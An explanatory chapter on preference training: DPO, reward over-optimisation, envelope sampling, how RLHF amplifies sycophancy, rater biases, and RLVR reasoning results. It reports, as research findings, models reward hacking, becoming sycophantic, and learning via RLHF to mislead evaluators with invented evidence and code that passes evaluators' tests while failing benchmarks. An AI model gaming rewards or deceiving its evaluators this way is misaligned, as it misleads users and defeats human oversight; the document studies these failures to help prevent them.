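PPO with a reward model is complicated to run, since the program must keep sampling responses and scoring them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Taking logarithms of π* = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z(x) and solving for the reward gives

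r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy π under training gives

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

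DPO minimises −log of this probability over the comparisons, using the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model. With β = 0.5, the predicted preference reaches 73% once training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

This removes a training stage and all the sampling, leaving a method about as simple as SFT. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the method matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning.

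In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs and gets no feedback on new responses. If the policy develops a flaw that appears in none of the pairs, no comparison will correct it. A reward model can score new responses, though its scores may be wrong.

The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of its earlier value, the ratio between them rises fivefold and the loss falls, even though the preferred response has become less likely. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which raters may never have seen.

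### Over-optimisation

A reward model approximates raters' judgements, and a policy trained on it for long enough can keep scoring higher while its responses get worse. This is called over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tracking the effect with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the score of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-N selection or PPO, and measured how the gold reward changed.

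The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a controls the early gain and b controls how quickly it fades. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β isn't the KL weight.) The researchers chose these forms because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they did test the best-of-N curve, which they had chosen using data up to N = 1,000, by extending it to N = 60,000, and it still fitted well.

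With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, when d = a/(2b) = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, over forty times as many, the gold reward drops to 1.16 even though the proxy reward is higher.

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. True quality would still rise whenever the proxy score did, but on average only half as much, because the highest-scoring responses score well partly because of noise.

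Quality can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw, even though the extra length doesn't improve them. This explanation fits the finding that larger reward models had a smaller b, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

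With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Above that number, more data led to a higher gold reward. A larger policy started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

The gold reward was itself a model's score, so these curves don't account for raters sometimes choosing a response that only looks good. They also don't cover a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

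DPO also over-optimises, even though it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality, and found that the curve Gao fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for response length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

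### When to stop, and how much data helps

If quality peaks and then falls, a developer can try to stop optimizing near the peak, and a KL penalty has roughly that effect. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the gold reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

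How far is it safe to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified model, response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. If K is the KL divergence a policy may use, its average gain over the starting policy is at most

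s × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The number of comparisons limits how much selection can improve responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so the most one can do is pick the best of those 2M. The best of 10 normal draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

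The bound suggests that K should grow with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. A developer can use this to judge how the distance should grow with the dataset, but not exactly where to stop, because p is hard to know.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy without label noise, this form explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak in that case, though it is stronger for the larger proxies. A straight line in M explained only 57%, which is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns. If the gain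 were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

The experiment's design limits what a developer can learn from it. The researchers used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. The researchers also used no human labels, and they used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy.

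### New comparisons and ensembles

Which comparisons a developer collects can matter as much as how many. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going forever. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and nobody was judging the policy's new behaviour. People could correct such mistakes when they judged fresh clips throughout training.

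Iterated RLHF applies the same idea to language models. After some training, raters compare the current policy's responses, and the developer updates the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold reward is b × d, so four rounds would multiply it by about 2.4. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each extra round also requires another batch of human labels and another training run.

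Developers can use an ensemble to look for a reward model's mistakes without collecting new labels. They train several reward models, for example on different random samples of the comparisons, and check where the scores disagree. Suppose three models score one response 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6. The second response has the higher average, but probably only because one model scored it too high. Using the lowest score instead of the average favours the first response.

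In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models. They also asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this made performance worse. Aouad and colleagues cite later studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This limit is to be expected, because reward models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake and agree on a wrong score.

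### Envelope sampling

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain an invented fact, and the reward model scores those 1 point above the rest. On a random sample, the reward model will look right 99% of the time. But with β = 0.2, the KL-penalised solution multiplies the probability of each bad response by about 148 relative to the good ones, so 60% of the trained policy's responses will contain an invented fact.

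Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which responses experts should label if they can label only a few before training. Labelling the starting model's typical responses would mostly miss the 1%. Their method, envelope sampling, looks for responses that training might make common. For each response y, it considers every reward f that is reasonably close to the current one, and takes the highest probability that any of the resulting policies π_f would give to y:

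probability of choosing y for labelling ∝ max over f of π_f(y)

A developer can sample from this distribution by training a policy on the uncorrected reward, generating responses from it, and keeping the rarer ones more often. The researchers prove that the distribution minimises a worst-case bound on the harm the faulty reward can cause. The proof assumes that the true reward is close to the current one, which a developer usually can't check.

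In one experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors and patients, and a model grader scored them for completeness. The grader rewarded notes that listed vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the small model had invented them. The researchers corrected the grader's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the small model with DPO. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The share rose to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the starting model and fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. Overall quality, scored by GPT-5.6 Terra rather than physicians, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 in the first case and rose to 0.658 in the second. Envelope sampling therefore prevented a serious decline but barely improved on the starting model.

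A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the user's, and initially chose the user's 3.1% of the time. A grader told to reward agreement with the user would have raised this to 37.7%. After correction with 256 labels from the starting model, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope samples it was 2.1%. Because each question had only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the trained policy exactly. For open-ended text, they would have to find the bad responses by sampling.

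## What human raters reward without meaning to

In the trivia experiment, the researchers told the grader to reward agreement with the user. Human raters get no such instruction, but they can still favour agreement, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit in the model. The result is sycophancy, where a model endorses what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

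Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a model that usually confirms a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. One response says they are basically right, and another says that muscle can't turn into fat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55/45 split implies a reward gap of 0.20. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2.0), or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. At β = 0.05, it agrees 93% of the time.

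### Why agreement grows

Consider only prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for the exact optimum,

share agreeing after training − share agreeing before = Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

The covariance is over responses from the starting model. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) In words, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to get larger weights exp(r/β) than correcting ones. If p is the share of responses that agree at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the change is

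p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

In the muscle example, the increase is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.44 − 1) / 2.29 = 0.45, which takes agreement from 20% to 65%. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the increase is small if the model almost never endorses the false belief to begin with.

If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, so only the average rewards matter, and agreement becomes more common when agreeing responses have the higher average. With a smaller β, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while 95% of correcting responses get 0 and 5% get 3, for an average of 0.15. At β = 1 agreement still becomes more common, but at β = 0.5 it becomes less common, because the few high-scoring corrections are weighted so heavily. Best-of-N selection works similarly, except that a response's weight depends on its rank among the starting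 model's responses.

The rewards themselves come from raters. For each pair of an agreeing response y₁ and a correcting response y₀, take the log-odds that raters choose y₁, then average over pairs:

B(x) = average of log( P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁) )

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 10% of agreeing responses grovel, and raters choose these over a correction only 1% of the time but choose the other agreeing responses 60% of the time. Raters then pick agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet B is −0.09, so gentle training would make agreement rarer.

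Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement because an agreeing answer seems kinder or because they share the prompt writer's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

Researchers measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, sampling N responses from a different model and keeping the one with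 the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

The sign test is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure is less solid. The researchers gave the language model different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting responses, so the reward models may partly have favoured an encouraging tone. One prompt also asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a misconception.

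Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

λ = β × log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if that is negative

In the muscle example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 20%. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result among policies that agree no more often than the starting model. It doesn't remove sycophancy the starting model already has.

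The researchers didn't train a model with this penalty, though they cite an earlier study in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The hard part is probably detecting agreement, because a response can endorse a belief by leaving out the facts against it. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### How much do raters prefer agreement?

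In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Newer models are sycophantic too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a user's stated opinion led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families.

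To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They predicted raters' choices from those features alone with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but training at β = 0.1 on a 56/44 preference multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 11.

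Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also chose these fuller corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 samples, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive sycophancy.

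One kind of sycophancy, repeating a user's misattribution of a poem, became less common under best-of-N selection with the same reward model but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

Agreeing with a user is often correct, which weakens much of this evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model grader to judge how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website where users vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (which has raters from five countries).

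| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was appropriate. When users made accurate factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For false claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

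Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters generally prefer flattery. That seems right, but a reward model can still learn to reward agreement with false claims from examples where agreement was warranted. This may happen if agreeing responses tend to win in the training data and the data include too few false claims where correction wins. The high Chatbot Arena figure also fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

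### Length, formatting and confident tone

Raters favour other features that are only loosely related to quality, such as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones, and cites a 2020 study in which controlling for length reduced the measured preference for trained models. Some of this preference is reasonable because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But in one study, a model trained against a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes produced longer but worse responses.

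*compar:IA* (2026), about a French government website for comparing models, warns that confident wording, emojis and a conversational style may also win votes on the site when the information is no better, and that some users may not read both responses before voting. The paper does not measure these effects. Sharma and colleagues did measure assertiveness, which was among the features that changed a choice by no more than about 6 points.

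These features often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one raters respond to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separates them by using a language model to rewrite a response with more of one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly constant. It then compares reward models' choices between the two versions with human choices on 100 examples per feature.

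Correcting for length alone may shift the bias to other features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 each for length, confidence and agreement. If a developer removes the length bonus, the other two still add 0.4, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a confident, agreeing answer by about 55. If training then moves the policy as far from its starting point as before, more of that movement goes into those two features.

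### Errors that raters miss

A rater may want accurate answers and still reward wrong ones because the mistakes are hard to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more convincing. They used 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

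For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with PPO against a reward model built either from people's judgements of such arguments or from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had written in a pilot study. Evaluators then had three minutes to check each reading answer and ten to check each program.

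| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading model produced more believable made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but had an error that was easy to see.

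The main cause of this result was the gap between the reward and correctness, rather than careless evaluators or reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators were experienced readers or programmers, earned more for correct decisions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

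Experts with more time would probably have caught the errors in many cases. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the reading benchmark's answer key, so careful readers can find the right answers. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary their evaluators' skill or time, so the experiment didn't measure how much either would help. Careful labels also help only to the extent that the reward model reproduces that care. One of the reading rewards was based on judgements of arguments by people with no time limit, yet training on it still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved by 24 points.

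Another approach is to give raters a model-written critique of each response, or a debate between two models. Wen and colleagues cite work on both, including a 2024 study that, according to its title, found that model critics help people catch bugs. They point out that most of these studies hadn't tested the kind of subtle, misleading errors that their own training produced. A critique can also be wrong in ways that the rater can't check.

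Researchers also tried to detect flawed code with a classifier on the model's internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the programming model trained with RLHF.

Model graders make similar mistakes, as they did with the invented vital signs in the clinical-notes experiment. The percentages from 2024 probably don't apply to current models, which make fewer mistakes on tasks like these but may also produce more convincing arguments for the mistakes they do make.

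### One reward for raters who disagree

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a brief or a detailed answer, and 60% of raters prefer the brief one. With Bradley-Terry rewards, the KL-penalised optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β:

odds of the brief answer = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the model gives the brief answer 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at β = 0.1 about 98%, so the 40% of raters who prefer detail almost never get it. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the reward model has already learned the split correctly.

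Liu and colleagues list the heterogeneity of human feedback among the problems statisticians should work on. A natural proposal is to learn a separate reward for each group of raters. Suppose 60% of raters choose the brief answer 88% of the time, and the other 40% choose the detailed one 88% of the time. Pooling their choices gives a 58/42 split in favor of the brief answer, and a model trained on that split with β = 0.1 gives the brief answer 96% of the time. Separate rewards would preserve the strength of each group's preference.

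The developer still has to decide how to use the two rewards. Maximising the reward of whichever group is worse off would make the model give each answer half the time. The model could instead adapt its answer to each user's group, or try to find an answer that both groups accept. Researchers tried the last approach in 2022 by fine-tuning models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences.

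Adapting answers to the user could bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They didn't test models trained with group rewards, but any system that uses a person's identity to choose a style of answer could also use it to predict which false beliefs to endorse.

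### Are prohibitions easier to learn?

Cheng's position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which reports no experiments, argues that developers should ask less often which response is better and more often what is wrong with a response. What makes a response better depends on the user, the situation and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can describe it fully, and the reward model learns simple correlates such as agreement with the user. By contrast, a response either breaks a prohibition such as "do not fabricate citations" or doesn't. Each new prohibition rules out more bad responses, and Cheng claims that with enough of them, almost any remaining response will be acceptable.

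That last step depends on the starting model. Suppose 1% of its responses are excellent, 60% are harmless but useless, and 39% contain an error. Removing every response that contains an error raises the excellent share to only 1.6%.

The empirical support is also weaker than it looks. Cheng cites a study in which penalising wrong mathematics answers, without rewarding right ones, matched PPO. But a program can reliably identify wrong answers in mathematics, so the result may be due more to the reliable check than to the use of prohibitions. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence that Claude is less sycophantic because Anthropic trained it with written principles. But their study found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and that GPT-4 was the most robust when users suggested wrong answers. Claude 2's reward model also learned helpfulness from human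 preferences.

In Community Alignment, a large set of comparisons, raters slightly preferred less agreeable responses to some kinds of false claim. This suggests that comparisons don't inherently reward sycophancy, and that the choice of raters and instructions matters. Cheng also predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic, but Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

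Prohibitions probably give cleaner labels where people can agree on what counts as a violation, as with a made-up citation. "Do not endorse false beliefs" is harder to apply, because the rater has to know the truth and recognise implied agreement. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and would keep comparisons for them. Some sycophancy is also hard to prohibit. Excessive praise for a user's poem, for example, may contain no false statement.

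## Rewards that a program can check

For some requests, a short program can compute the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so nobody has to judge the response. Training a model with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An answer checker gives no credit for flattery, length or a confident tone, which removes several biases that human raters introduce, but it also gives no credit for any other quality that it doesn't check.

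Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the checks behind two of DeepSeek's reasoning models. In mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a marked box. The program extracts the contents, compares them with a reference answer, and gives 1 if they match. This takes some care, because 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, so developers often use algebra software for the comparison. Other tasks need other checks:

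| Task | What the program extracts | What it compares this with | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | the answer in the box | a reference answer | whether the steps are valid |
| Multiple-choice science | the chosen option | the correct option | whether the model guessed |
| Code | the whole program | hidden test cases | untested inputs, readability |
| Format | tags around the reasoning | a required layout | the content |

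A proof has no short answer to extract, so DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data. (A proof in a formal language such as Lean is an exception, because a program can check every step.)

A score of 0 or 1 also treats all failures alike and all passes alike. A solution with one slip in the last line gets 0, the same as a page of nonsense. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct guess.

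For code, the reward is only as reliable as the tests. DeepSeek's researchers collected 7,655 competition problems whose original tests weren't public, and had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. They kept only the tests that known correct solutions passed and that caught known incorrect ones. These tests should work well against the mistakes in those solutions, but a model in training may make different mistakes.

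### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO without any SFT beforehand. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled responses to each, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

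The responses also grew much longer, and the model checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. The reward wasn't based on length or checking, but responses that included a check were presumably correct more often, so training made them more common. When the researchers doubled the maximum length of a response late in the run, both accuracy and length jumped.

This is a remarkable result for such a simple reward, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had already seen many examples of written reasoning. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages of answers that OpenAI's models had written.

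R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither flaw lowered the reward, so training did not discourage them. Training for its successor, R1, added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so a solution with 90 of 100 words in that language would earn 0.9. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

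DeepSeek began R1's training with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions. After this stage, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on one benchmark) but scored only 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised its AIME score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

### Does RLVR teach new abilities?

An increase from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it became more reliable on problems it already solved now and then. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is

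1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented example, a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. After training, its chance is 90% on 60% of the problems and zero on the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 54%, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They worked mostly with Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

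With so many attempts, a model could easily reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Coding benchmarks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, showed the same pattern.

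Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm probably isn't the cause. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to match the base model's randomness, helped only slightly. But distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but doesn't extend its abilities beyond the base model's.

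### Replies from 2026

A fall in pass@256 can hide new successes, because it shows only the net change in the number of problems solved. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model solved some problems early in training that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts will still fail all 256 attempts in 28% of tests, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems.

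Chen and colleagues blame the losses on continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If p, the chance that a single sample is correct, rises slightly, pass@k rises by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 256, this factor is about 200 when p is 0.1% but almost zero when p is 1/8. Once a model gets one sample in eight right, more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on fewer solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

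Further evidence suggests that much of the reward gained in training doesn't carry over to new problems. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) regularly replaced the accumulated weight changes with their largest single component, which discards most of their detail. The model earned clearly lower rewards in training than one trained normally, but did almost as well on test problems.

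When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight samples were wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no correct sample to reinforce, training could presumably only shift probability from the wrong answers to others. This is possible because their reward rule gives a wrong answer −1, whereas GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group fails.

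Problems that the base model rarely solves are the most at risk, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight samples will contain no correct answer. In the paper's simplified model, the policy can commit to a wrong approach before it samples a correct one.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where the alternatives disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew exactly which ones the model no longer found. Most of the change came before the first calculation. The trained model could still complete many of the solutions it had stopped starting. When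 the researchers supplied just the first number and operation of a neglected group of solutions, its success rate within that group rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

Whether training appears to expand or reduce what a model can solve also depends on the starting point of the comparison. In one of their runs, pass@256 was 22.8% for the base model and 38.5% at the end of training, but fewer than 3% of the base model's responses were in a valid format. By step 50, when the model had learned the format, pass@256 was 59.6%, and it fell from there to the final 38.5%.

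Curriculum training had the largest effect of these methods, but it combines a verifiable reward with SFT on a stronger model's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses to each training problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. The stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers trained the original model on those solutions before continuing with GRPO. They repeated this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

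Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts, but they failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

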